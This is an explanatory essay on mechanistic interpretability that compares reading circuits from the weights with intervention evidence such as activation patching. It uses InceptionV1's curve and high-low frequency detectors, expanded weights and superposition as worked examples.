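# From reading weights to patching activations as evidence for neural circuits

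## The 2020 claim and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers try to recover the algorithm inside a network, much as a programmer might reverse-engineer a compiled program. They work from the network's weights and activations. Training fixes the weights, which set how strongly one unit affects another. Activations are the values those units take when the network runs, and they vary with the input.

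In March 2020, a group at OpenAI published *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. They wrote that one can "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights", although they had expected the connections between the network's units to be a mess. The reader must first understand the features that the weights connect, a condition that people can easily omit when they repeat the claim. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a wheel or a floppy ear.

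Some of the same people soon began studying language models, where research came to rely mostly on another kind of evidence. Researchers run the model on chosen inputs, change some of its activations and measure the effect on the output. Whether that means giving up the 2020 claim depends on exactly what the claim was.

*Zoom In* proposes that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights join features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues called these propositions deliberately speculative and modelled them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong. They define a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weighted edges between them in the original network. The circuits they studied often had fewer than a dozen features.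 Anyone can pick out some units and the weights between them, so the definition alone asserts very little. The substantive claim is that people can rigorously study and understand what such subgraphs compute.

### Neurons, weights and directions

A neuron in a network like InceptionV1 multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The function here is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take an invented neuron with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and weights 2 and −3. Its activation is

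$$\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 3x_2).$$

With $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the sum and the activation are both 0.5. With $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 1$, the sum is −2 and the activation is 0. The weights are the same in both runs. The first input excites the neuron because its weight is positive, and the second inhibits it because its weight is negative. Most real neurons also add a constant, called the bias, to the sum.

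Because of the ReLU, weights and experiments can give different evidence about the same neuron. In the second case, where the neuron is silent, raising $x_1$ from 0.5 to 1 lifts the sum from −2 to −1, and the activation stays at 0. In the first case, lowering $x_1$ from 1 to 0.5 drops the sum to −0.5, and the neuron switches off. Someone who experimented only on the silent case would conclude that $x_1$ does nothing, while someone who read only the weights would know that $x_1$ can matter, but not how often it does on real inputs.

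InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. A "neuron" in such a network is one detector repeated across the image, and the connection between two neurons is a grid of weights, one for each relative position. Olah and colleagues look most closely at a connection between two curve detectors, where the grid is 5 by 5. A positive weight in the top left corner means that the earlier detector excites the later one when the earlier one fires above and to the left of the later one's position.

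The activations of a layer, listed in order, form a vector. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in that layer. A single neuron is the simplest case, with weight one on itself and zero on the rest. Directions matter because a feature need not correspond to a single neuron. Suppose the two inputs to the invented neuron are themselves neurons, and some feature lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8) in their layer. One unit of the feature puts 0.6 on the first input and 0.8 on the second, so it adds 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = −1.2 to the sum. The feature therefore inhibits the neuron, with an effective weight of −1.2. *Zoom In* gives the general rule in its glossary: if $W$ holds the weights between two adjacent layers, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are directions in them, the edge between those directions has weight $n_1Wn_2^T$. This effective weight is not one of the stored weights, so a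 researcher has to choose a direction and then compute it.

Olah and colleagues knew that polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, make the choice hard. One such neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

Superposition is when a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it in small networks trained on artificial data. The directions in these networks can be nearly at right angles, so that one active feature looks like slight activity in others. The network can tolerate this noise as long as few features are active together.

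### Transformers

Large language models such as GPT-3 are transformers, and their parts differ enough from those of an image network that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, had to approach them in another way. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, the embedding, and that vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a running total. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output back in, so that the final vector at a position is

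$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \text{(everything the attention layers added)} + \text{(everything the MLP layers added)}.$$

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. Its attention pattern is the set of proportions in which it draws on those positions for a given input, such as nine tenths from one earlier word and one tenth from another. One set of weights determines where a head draws information from, and another determines what information it moves.

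An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. Its neurons are much like the invented one above, with a nonlinear function after the weighted sum. Elhage, Hume and colleagues note that these neurons rarely correspond to clean features in large language models. GPT-3 stacks 96 layers, alternating attention and MLP. At the end, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, which are scores for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

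The word "circuit" came to be used more loosely for transformers, where the nodes are often whole attention heads. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, calls the term "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined" and takes it to mean, roughly, a part of the model that does some understandable computation on interpretable features. He also distinguishes circuits that run from the model's input to its output from those that stop at an internal feature, as the curve circuits of InceptionV1 do. The looser usage matters for evidence because the 2020 definition includes the weighted edges, so a researcher has to specify them to describe a circuit. Under the looser usage, a circuit can be a list of the heads that matter for some behaviour, which a researcher could in principle compile without examining any weights.

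### The weight-editing test

Olah and colleagues wanted claims about circuits to be open to refutation, as claims in biology are, so they proposed a test. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. The test is trivial for the invented neuron. Changing the weight of −3 to 0 makes the second input irrelevant, so the activation on the input (0.5, 1) should rise from 0 to 1. They pointed out that statements about the behaviour of small enough circuits become mathematics in this way. They conceded that a fact about a handful of neurons is far from a fact about what the whole model does, but hoped that with enough effort researchers could break statements about whole models down into statements about circuits.

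Olah described an early attempt in a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (convolutional neural networks). His group removed InceptionV1's detector for heads and necks that face right, and the network then misclassified animals facing right, as they expected from their account of the circuit. Because the edit removed a whole unit, it confirms that the unit matters for the animals it appears to detect but doesn't test the individual weights around it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) took on a harder task in *Curve Circuits*, writing the weights of an artificial network by hand to imitate InceptionV1's curve detectors.

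The test remained difficult for language models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, complain that the usual methods, which model a network's activations with simpler functions, make it hard to edit the weights with predictable results. They split the weights of a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces and rewrote one piece by hand. That piece recognised the eyes of emoticons such as ;) and =), according to *Paper Summary* by Goodfire, the company where most of the work took place. The researchers changed its output to the vector that the model associates with the letter "o". The edited model then completed emoticons as shocked faces, without further training.

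The emoticon edit is closer to what the 2020 test requires, because the choice of edit followed from an account of what one piece of the weights does. A good prediction must also cover what stays the same, a requirement left implicit in the original wording, since an edit that wrecked the model would change its emoticons too. Goodfire reports that side effects on other behaviour were about as low as with fine-tuning, the ordinary method of training a model further to change it, although a gap in performance remained. This is still one edit to one behaviour of a small model. As with every edit of this kind, checking the prediction required running the altered model on actual text.

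### Three senses of "readable"

People who say that circuits are readable can mean claims of quite different strength.

The most ambitious claim is that a circuit is *readable from the weights alone*, meaning that someone with the weights and a description of the architecture could work out what the circuit computes without ever running the network. This is plausible where the weights connect directly to something whose meaning is already known. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) gives the familiar example of an image network's first layer, where the weights multiply the image's red, green and blue values directly, so people can display them as small pictures. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) adds transformers with attention layers but no MLP layers, because their mathematics lets researchers describe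 every operation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. Neither shortcut is available deeper inside most networks. From the weights 2 and −3, a reader can tell that the invented neuron weighs one input against another, but not what those inputs represent.

A circuit may instead be *readable once its features have labels*. Researchers first run the network to find out what the units at each end of a connection respond to. They collect images that make a neuron fire, or use feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step until it excites the neuron strongly. Voss and colleagues compare the resulting labels to variable names in a program. The researchers then read the weights. If the first input to the invented neuron responds to floppy ears and the second to pointed ears, the weights 2 and −3 describe a floppy-ear detector that is suppressed by pointed ears.

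This is what "weight reading" usually means, and it is what was claimed in 2020. In his talk, Olah presented it as two steps, neurons first and weights second, and called neither easy. At the time, his group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. The neuron labels rest on data, so a mistake in them carries over to the reading of the weights. If the "floppy ear" neuron also fires for some rare object that nobody tested, the reading will be wrong for that object.

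The method is still attractive because a weight is the same on every input. In his 2022 note, Olah argues that the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody can understand a network by trying inputs one after another. He contrasts this with the network's parameters, which are a finite description of what it does on all inputs. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still describe the field's ambitious hope as being able to read a network like a program, with a description that holds in every context.

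The weakest claim is that a circuit is *recoverable only by intervening on particular inputs*. Under this claim, the weights do not settle what the circuit does, even between well-labelled features, so researchers have to stop the model partway through a run, replace an activation, let the run continue and compare the outputs. In activation patching, for instance, the replacement value comes from a run on a different input. Such evidence is data-dependent and may hold only for inputs like the ones tested. The silent neuron, whose first input seemed to do nothing, is the simplest example of this problem. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) make the same distinction between explaining why a model behaved as it did on one example and "global circuit analysis", which would support reasoning about the model more broadly.

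The word "only" matters in that last claim because researchers also intervene on circuits whose weights they have read. They do so to check the reading, and the weight-editing test requires it. So a study's reliance on interventions does not by itself show that the weights were unreadable. Researchers may not have tried to read them, or may have tried and failed, and these two cases call for different conclusions.

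## How curve and frequency detectors were read from convolutional weights

InceptionV1 is small enough that Olah's group could hope to study its neurons one by one. From March 2020, the online journal Distill published their findings as a series of short articles, which it described as early-stage exploratory research. Two families of neurons show the method most clearly: curve detectors, which are unsurprising in a vision system, and high-low frequency detectors, which the group had not expected.

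### From one neuron to an algorithm

Both families sit near the start of the network, where three layers called conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b follow one another. A neuron in one of these layers computes its activation at position $(x, y)$ roughly as

$$a(x,y) = \text{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} W_c(i,j)\,a_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big),$$

where $a_c$ is the activation of input neuron $c$ in the layer before, $b$ is the bias, and $W_c(i,j)$ is the weight on that input at an offset of $i$ across and $j$ down. In a 5 by 5 grid the offsets run from −2 to 2.

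To understand a neuron, a researcher first sorts its inputs by the size of their weights and keeps those with the largest. The remaining weights form a long tail with too many to inspect. *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges that it is not known how much this tail contributes to the neuron's behavior.

The next step is to label the neurons. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and changes the image only in ways that make the neuron fire more, so it shows what causes the firing and not just what correlates with it. Researchers can also optimise a batch of images together and reward them for differing from one another, which can reveal a second, unrelated trigger. But the resulting images are extreme and artificial, so researchers also collect dataset examples, the real photographs that make the neuron fire. Looking at only the strongest of these can mislead, so Gorton (2024), in *The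 Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, sampled photographs from ten bands of activation, from zero up to the maximum.

The researcher then draws each input's grid as a small picture, with one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones, and sets it beside the image that labels the input. They infer an algorithm from which inputs excite the neuron, which inhibit it, and where in the grid they do so. For example, one car detector has weights that favour windows in the upper part of its grid and wheels in the lower part, so anyone who knows what a car looks like can see what the neuron does with its inputs.

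Many of these neurons belong to branches in which a 1 by 1 convolution first reduces the layer to a few channels, and a larger convolution then processes those channels. The published grids show the two sets of weights multiplied together. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores the ReLU between the two convolutions, so even these textbook readings involve a small approximation.

### Curve detectors

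The curve detectors in mixed3b respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. They respond a little more when the two sides of the curve differ in colour, and when short lines cross the curve at right angles. The group did not count neurons as curve detectors if they use curves to detect something else, such as a circle or a spiral.

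The curve detectors' largest inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors from earlier in the network. When an early curve detector has the same orientation as a later one, the strong positive weights in the 5 by 5 grid between them lie along a curve, and the weights around them are close to zero or slightly negative. This is because each point along a long arc contains a short stretch of curve with roughly the same orientation, and the early detector fires there. The later neuron adds up these responses along the path the arc should take, so it gets a large total from a complete arc but not from a stray fragment.

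The weights along the path are negative for an early detector of the opposite orientation, so a curve that bends the other way lowers the total. When an early detector is slightly out of line with the later one, its positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the two agree better. This pattern is expected if the neuron responds to a matching tangent at each point, but not if it is only a crude curve template.

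The pattern also rotates. A curve detector turned by 90 degrees has grids turned by 90 degrees, and it draws on early detectors that are turned by the same amount. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this equivariance. In general a function is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output. Here, rotating the image has roughly the same effect as swapping each curve detector's activation with that of a neighbour in the family. For the weights it means that

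$$W_{a \to b} \approx W_{T(a) \to T(b)},$$

where $T$ replaces a neuron with its rotated counterpart and also turns the grid.

This symmetry makes the reading easier to check. Someone who thinks they understand one curve detector can predict the grids of the others before looking at them, without running the network again. The four detectors in the published diagram follow this symmetry, but the group chose them for their clean weights and even spacing, so they are the tidiest examples in the family.

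They also trained a new network in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. By their own account, its accuracy was abysmal because they had made no effort to tune it. It still learned analogues of InceptionV1's detectors for curves, boundaries and parted fur. They took this as a successful prediction, and the result makes it less likely that the curve family was an accident of one training run.

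### The seven arguments and the hand-written circuit

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, in response to sceptics who doubted that such neurons detect anything so definite. The last three arguments use evidence from circuits.

| Argument | What the group did and found | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Optimised images to make the neurons fire, and reliably got curves | Running the network |
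| Dataset examples | Found curves at the expected orientation in the photographs that excite the neurons most, and flawed or tilted curves in those that excite them moderately | Running the network |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves on various backgrounds; the neurons fired only near their own orientation, and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners | Running the network |
| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs that excite one neuron; it gradually fell silent while the next in the family began to fire | Running the network |
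| Feature implementation | Read a curve-detecting algorithm from the incoming weights | Weights between labelled neurons |
| Feature use | Followed the outgoing weights to detectors of circles, spirals and 3D curvature, which use the curves as expected | Weights between labelled neurons |
| Handwritten circuit | Set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same algorithm | Weights, then running both networks |

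The four arguments from running the network cover only images that somebody collected, drew or optimised, but the argument from implementation can also cover stimuli that nobody tested. If some texture also made a curve detector fire, some of the neuron's incoming weights would have to produce that effect, so a search of the weights could find it even if no test image contained the texture. The group saw no sign of a second cause, but they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights, so they claimed only that any other stimulus must be rare or must excite the neurons less.

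The hand-written circuit is a stricter test of the reading than a diagram or a verbal account, which can leave details vague. To build a working network, someone has to choose a number for every weight. Olah built the first version, and Cammarata extended it for *Curve Circuits*. The group then showed synthetic curves to both the hand-written network and the trained one, and reported that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations. *Zoom In* had described the match a little more strongly, as a significant resemblance.

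This agreement is good evidence that the algorithm the researchers described is enough to produce curve detection like InceptionV1's. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1's neurons do nothing else. The synthetic curves vary in ways the researchers already thought important, so two networks could agree on all of them and still differ on an unusual photograph. Comparing responses is also an experiment on activations, because the researchers used the weights to design the algorithm but had to run the networks to test it.

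*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) tested whether a shape detector combines simpler curve detectors. If it does, arcs at different rotations should reach it through different weights. The study pruned the network down to the weights that preserve a single neuron's response to chosen images, which were 90-degree arcs of varying size and rotation. Arcs at different rotations needed separate sets of weights, while arcs at the same rotation but different sizes shared one. This result fits the compositional account. It depends on the choice of arcs, but not on a person recognizing a pattern in a grid of weights.

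### What happened to the labels

Every reading of the curve circuit assumes that individual neurons are the right units to connect. Later work on InceptionV1 has complicated this assumption.

The ten curve detectors cover orientations unevenly, leaving gaps where no neuron responds strongly. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others filled several of the gaps. Gorton also examined a neuron that the original group had listed as a "double curve" detector because it responds to two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into a feature for each curve and a third feature for both. When Gorton trained further autoencoders under more pressure to be sparse, the third feature shrank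 and the two single-curve features grew, as one would expect if the network were storing two separate curve features partly in one neuron. Gorton presented these as early examples and did not systematically test how typical they are.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that both the neurons and Gorton's features are fragments of one object. Their method replaces single directions with blocks of directions, so that a feature can have a shape. One block stayed active for curves of every orientation. As they rotated a synthetic curve through a full turn, the block's contribution to the activations traced a closed loop. Waves that repeat once, twice and three times per turn accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the loop's variance. The wave that repeats twice has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues use it to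 explain why the responses of some neurons that the original group catalogued repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360.

These findings change the description of the published weights, but not the weights themselves or the arithmetic they perform. In the 2020 account, ten detectors each receive support from matching detectors in the previous layer, while in the 2026 account, the ten neurons sample a continuous representation of orientation at ten rather arbitrary places. Both new descriptions came from activations, as did the original labels. I still expect the old weight diagram to remain a rough approximation of the newer account, but Fel and colleagues analyze how curves are represented and don't trace the weights that build that representation.

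### High-low frequency detectors

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness changes across an image. Feathers and fine print have high frequency, and a blurred background has low frequency. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to high frequency on one side and low frequency on the other. The photographs that excite them include a hummingbird's head feathers against a soft background and the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen. Some of these photographs contain a change in frequency without an object's edge, so the neurons are not simply boundary detectors.

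To check the label, the group drew patterns with a different frequency on each side, then varied the orientation and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered all 360 degrees. These experiments show what the neurons respond to, but not how the network builds them.

The frequency detectors could plausibly have gotten their orientation in two ways. Their inputs might already be oriented, as the inputs to the curve detectors are. For instance, a neuron in conv2d2 might detect a change of texture from left to right. Alternatively, the inputs might detect high or low frequency regardless of direction, and the orientation would come from the positions of each detector's positive and negative weights. In the equivariance article, Olah and colleagues call the first arrangement equivariant→equivariant and the second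 invariant→equivariant.

If the inputs were oriented, differently oriented detectors would draw on different, correspondingly rotated inputs. Otherwise, every detector would use the same inputs and only the weight grids would rotate. The group found the second pattern. Most of the strong inputs to one detector fell into two clusters, one that excited it on the left and inhibited it on the right, and one that did the reverse. The same two clusters recurred across the whole family, in different spatial arrangements.

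To summarise the clusters, the group used a one-sided form of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a large table of numbers by a few simpler parts. For detector $d$ and input neuron $c$, the approximation is

$$W_{d,c}(i,j) \approx S^{\text{HF}}_d(i,j)\,C^{\text{HF}}_c + S^{\text{LF}}_d(i,j)\,C^{\text{LF}}_c.$$

The nonnegative numbers $C$, which all the detectors share, specify how much each input neuron belongs to a factor. The grids $S$, whose entries can have either sign, specify where each detector places the factor. The five leading inputs from conv2d2 to the high-frequency (HF) factor have coefficients from 0.93 to 0.55, and the five leading inputs to the low-frequency (LF) factor have coefficients from 0.44 to 0.34. Each detector's two grids have nearly opposite signs, so one factor usually excites the detector at positions where the other inhibits it.

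### A worked example

Suppose a detector responds to fine texture on the left and smoothness on the right. Its two grids might be

$$S^{\text{HF}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 2 & 0 & -2 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{\text{LF}} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -2 & 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

These numbers are invented, although the group did notice a similar 1-2-1 pattern in the columns of the real weights.

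The first image patch has feathers on the left and blurred sky on the right. Let the HF factor have activations of 1, 0.5 and 0 from left to right in every row, and the LF factor 0, 0.5 and 1. The HF grid contributes (1 + 2 + 1) × 1 = 4 from its left column and nothing from the other two. The LF grid contributes another 4 from its right column. The total is 8, and with no bias the ReLU outputs 8.

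The second patch is the mirror image, with sky on the left and feathers on the right. The HF factor is now active where its weights are negative, so it contributes −4. The LF factor does the same, and the ReLU turns the total of −8 into 0. A patch covered evenly in feathers also gives 0, because the positive and negative columns of the HF grid cancel. The detector therefore responds to a change in frequency in one direction, although neither of its inputs has a direction. Rotating both grids 90° clockwise gives a detector for texture above and smoothness below.

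### Which part the weights settled

A researcher could have found from the weights alone that the same inputs recur across the family and that the grids rotate, without knowing what any of the input neurons responded to. To call the factors "high frequency" and "low frequency", though, the group had to run the network. They showed it single-frequency patterns at various angles. Each factor responded to the frequencies its name suggests, mostly regardless of angle. This also confirmed that the inputs were unoriented, which the second hypothesis requires.

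One input, a neuron in conv2d2, fit less neatly because it already detects a contrast between textures and so has a direction of its own. Its weights to the high-low frequency detector matched those of the other high-frequency inputs, perhaps because it responds more strongly to high frequencies in general. The neuron's label alone would have suggested that the detector used its direction, but then the grid of weights between them should have contained a solid positive stripe down the middle, and it didn't.

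The group also worried that the architecture had made the factors look cleaner than they otherwise would. The squeeze between conv2d2 and mixed3a forces the multiplied-out weights into a form much like the one NMF fits. So they repeated the factorisation in other networks, including some without the squeeze, and recovered similar factors.

Of the twenty neurons in the next layer, mixed3b, with the largest total weights from the detector family, eight help to detect boundaries. These often respond the same way whichever side has the high frequency, which makes sense because either arrangement can mark a boundary. As a result, the two directions cancel when the weights are multiplied through both layers, so the expanded weights are misleading here.

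### Dog heads, other networks and mice

The curve and frequency circuits each span two layers. Olah and colleagues also described a higher-level circuit that detects dog heads across four layers. It has one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other over several steps, and later neurons respond to either one. The spatial weights make sense here too, since a detector for a head with a neck responds to the head only on the correct side. The group was somewhat surprised that training had produced this, because the network could have just detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. They noted that more direct connections also bypass the two pathways, so the diagram shows only some of the routes.

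At these layers, drawing synthetic stimuli or measuring tuning takes much more work, but the group argued that circuit evidence stays easy to apply. This is true of the weights themselves, but interpreting them still requires labels such as "snout" and "neck", which are harder to verify than the angle of a curve.

The group also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, though in 2020 they called their evidence for universality anecdotal. High-low frequency detectors appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. The two-factor structure in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a residual network is more informative, because it concerns how the networks build the feature and not only whether they have it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extends the comparison to three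 vision transformers, where features for lines at different angles combine into curve detectors.

High-low frequency detectors may also have a biological counterpart. *Zoom In* mentioned that some neuroscientists considered them a candidate for a feature of brains that artificial networks could predict. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, recorded neurons in mice, trained a model to predict their responses, used it to design images that should excite each neuron, and showed those images to the same mice. Many neurons responded to almost any crop of a preferred texture on one side of their receptive field and to a fixed pattern on the other. In about three quarters of the neurons they analysed, the texture side preferred the higher frequencies. The resemblance is striking but partial, since both factors in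 InceptionV1 respond to frequency in general, without needing a fixed pattern. It also concerns only what the neurons respond to, so it can't show that mice use the same circuit.

### Why this network suited the method

These readings were possible partly because InceptionV1's weights stay fixed across images and positions, so one grid of weights describes a connection completely. Researchers can also read the strength and sign of each connection directly from an artificial network. *Visualizing Weights* points out that neuroscientists who map a brain's wiring learn which neurons connect, but would very much like to know the strength and sign of each connection as well.

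The ReLU makes weights easier to interpret because it never outputs a negative number. A positive weight from a ReLU neuron can therefore only excite the next neuron, and a negative weight can only inhibit it. If activations could take either sign, a reader would also need to know the sign of the activation to determine the weight's effect.

Convolution also arranges the weights in the same two dimensions as the image, so a curve of positive weights looks like a curve, and people are good at recognising shapes. Hardly anyone would spot the algorithm if the same weights were in a shuffled list, even though they would describe the same computation.

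Finally, people can picture the inputs, because feature visualisation produces images that they can often name at a glance. Early layers are especially convenient because they are only a few steps from the pixels and their neurons often come in families. A researcher who has labelled one curve detector has a good idea of what to look for in the other nine.

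## What weight reading missed in the image network

The curve and frequency readings connect neurons that people could label, and each spans a single step between layers. In many places, InceptionV1 has units in between that nobody could label, and the group usually skipped them. *Visualizing Weights* explains how, and describes a circuit where skipping a layer gives the wrong answer.

### Multiplying weights across layers

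The units researchers most needed to skip were in the bottlenecks, where a 1 by 1 convolution reduces the number of channels before a larger convolution. These few channels carry so much information that they are often polysemantic. A researcher reading the circuit one step at a time soon comes to units that have no usable name.

Expanded weights connect the labelled neurons on either side directly. Let $x$ be the activations of the wide layer before the bottleneck, $W_1$ the weights into the bottleneck and $W_2$ the weights out of it. Leaving out biases, the network computes the first expression below, and a researcher using expanded weights studies the second:

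$$z = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1x), \qquad z_{\text{expanded}} = W_2W_1x.$$

The product $W_2W_1$ has one entry for each pair of early and late neurons. In a convolutional network the grids also combine, so two successive 3 by 3 convolutions expand into a 5 by 5 grid. In practice, the group replaced each nonlinear operation with the closest linear one and took the gradient of the late neuron with respect to the early one. The gradient is the rate at which the late neuron's value changes with the early one's, and in a linear network it equals the expanded weight.

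Suppose a bottleneck has two units, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and a later neuron adds them together. Each unit mixes both inputs, so neither has a clear meaning. Multiplying out the weights while ignoring the ReLUs gives $2x_1$, so the later neuron seems to follow the first input and ignore the second. This holds only while both units stay above zero. For $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the units output 1.5 and 0.5, which sum to $2x_1$. For $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, they output 1 and 0, so the neuron receives 1 instead of the 0 calculated from the expanded weights.

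Expansion can also help when the middle layer is readable. One neuron in mixed3b detects black-and-white centres, and its strongest inputs are five neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. *Visualizing Weights* used the weights one layer further back to describe the joint effect of these inputs more simply, as detecting the absence of colour in the middle of the patch.

### The boundary detectors

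Expanding the weights fails for the boundary detectors in mixed3b because the two directions of frequency change cancel. In the article's example, neuron 89 in conv2d2 strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed boundary detector 345, two layers later, but that influence cancels out in the expanded weights between the two neurons.

A stripped-down version makes the arithmetic visible. Let $h_L$ and $h_R$ be the amount of high-frequency texture on the left and right of a patch, and let $x = h_L - h_R$. One frequency detector computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and its mirror image computes $\text{ReLU}(-x)$. The boundary detector adds them:

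$$\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x) = |x|.$$

Without the ReLUs, the sum is $x + (-x) = 0$ for every patch.

| Patch | $x$ | First detector | Mirror detector | Boundary detector | Prediction from expanded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers left, sky right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sky left, feathers right | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feathers everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who trusted the last column would conclude that texture has no effect on the boundary detector, but the detector responds only to texture on one side. A researcher can avoid this mistake by reading the two layers separately, seeing two opposed families of frequency detectors that both have positive weights to the boundary detector, and working out its response from there. But this requires a middle layer with labels. Without them, the researcher must skip that layer and hope that its nonlinearity doesn't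 matter, and can't tell from the expanded weights alone when it does.

*Visualizing Weights* suggests three remedies and leaves them for a future article. A researcher can find the largest gradient achievable between the two neurons, take the gradient on a particular example, or collect gradients over many examples and factor them into a few typical cases. On a given input, each ReLU either passes its value through or blocks it, so the gradient is

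$$W_2\,D(x)\,W_1,$$

where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each middle unit that is active and a 0 for each that is silent. The expanded weights are what remains when every entry is 1. In the simplified boundary circuit the two middle neurons are never active together, so the expanded weights describe a state that the network never enters.

The gradient with respect to $h_L$ is +1 when the feathers are on the left and −1 when they are on the right. Over a balanced set of photographs, these average to the same misleading zero, so the third remedy separates the gradients into cases. The largest achievable gradient, +1, shows that a strong connection exists but not when it operates. To learn when it operates, the researcher has to choose inputs and run the network. So by February 2021 the group was already recommending data-dependent evidence for an image-network circuit whose neurons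 it understood well.

### Gradients through a curve detector

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, later studied one of the original curve detectors using gradients computed separately for each image. They multiplied each earlier activation by the gradient of the curve detector with respect to that activation. The product, called an attribution, estimates how much the activation contributed on that image. They added up the positive and negative attributions separately, which distinguishes a neuron that stays near zero because it receives little excitation or inhibition from one that stays near zero because strong excitation and strong inhibition cancel out.

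Such sums are useful only if they roughly equal the neuron's real activation. Hamblin and colleagues checked this on class scores in several networks, using ImageNet's validation photographs. The totals correlated almost perfectly with the scores when attributions were measured at most layers, but badly when they were measured at the pixels. Batch normalisation, which many image networks use to rescale activations, also spoiled the match.

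For the curve detector, the photographs with the most inhibition contained curves facing the opposite way, as the 2020 reading of the weights would predict. Some images are easy to understand because a curve in one place excited the neuron while a curve elsewhere inhibited it. In others, excitation and inhibition came from the same spot through different channels, so a heat map marks that spot as the reason both for firing and for not firing.

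Superposition may explain some of these cases. To test this, Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six inputs. The exact solution repeats the boundary detector's method for each input, so it needs twelve hidden neurons, one for each sign of each input. With twelve, each input affected only its own output. With ten, eight or six, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and the inhibition suppressed those outputs. But not all inhibition comes from having too few neurons. A network that computes "one or the other but not both" needs inhibition even when it has more than enough. The experimenters could distinguish the two kinds because they knew in advance what function the network computed, which nobody knows for a deep layer of InceptionV1.

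The deeper layers did show a suggestive pattern. The photographs that most activated each neuron still differed almost entirely from neuron to neuron, but those with the largest total attributions were often the same. Overlapping features would produce this, but so might photographs that strongly activate the whole layer and raise every neuron's attributions at once. I'd therefore treat the overlap as weak evidence about how much superposition there is.

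### The long tail of small weights

The group's habit of reading only the largest weights is risky because many small weights, each negligible alone, can together determine a neuron's response. For example, suppose a neuron has one weight of 1 and 400 weights of size 0.05, with every input active at 1. If the small weights have random signs, their sum will typically be around 1 in size, about as large as the single large weight. If they all have the same sign, their sum will be 20 in size. A list sorted by size looks the same in both cases, and the small weights' combined effect also depends on which inputs tend to be active together.

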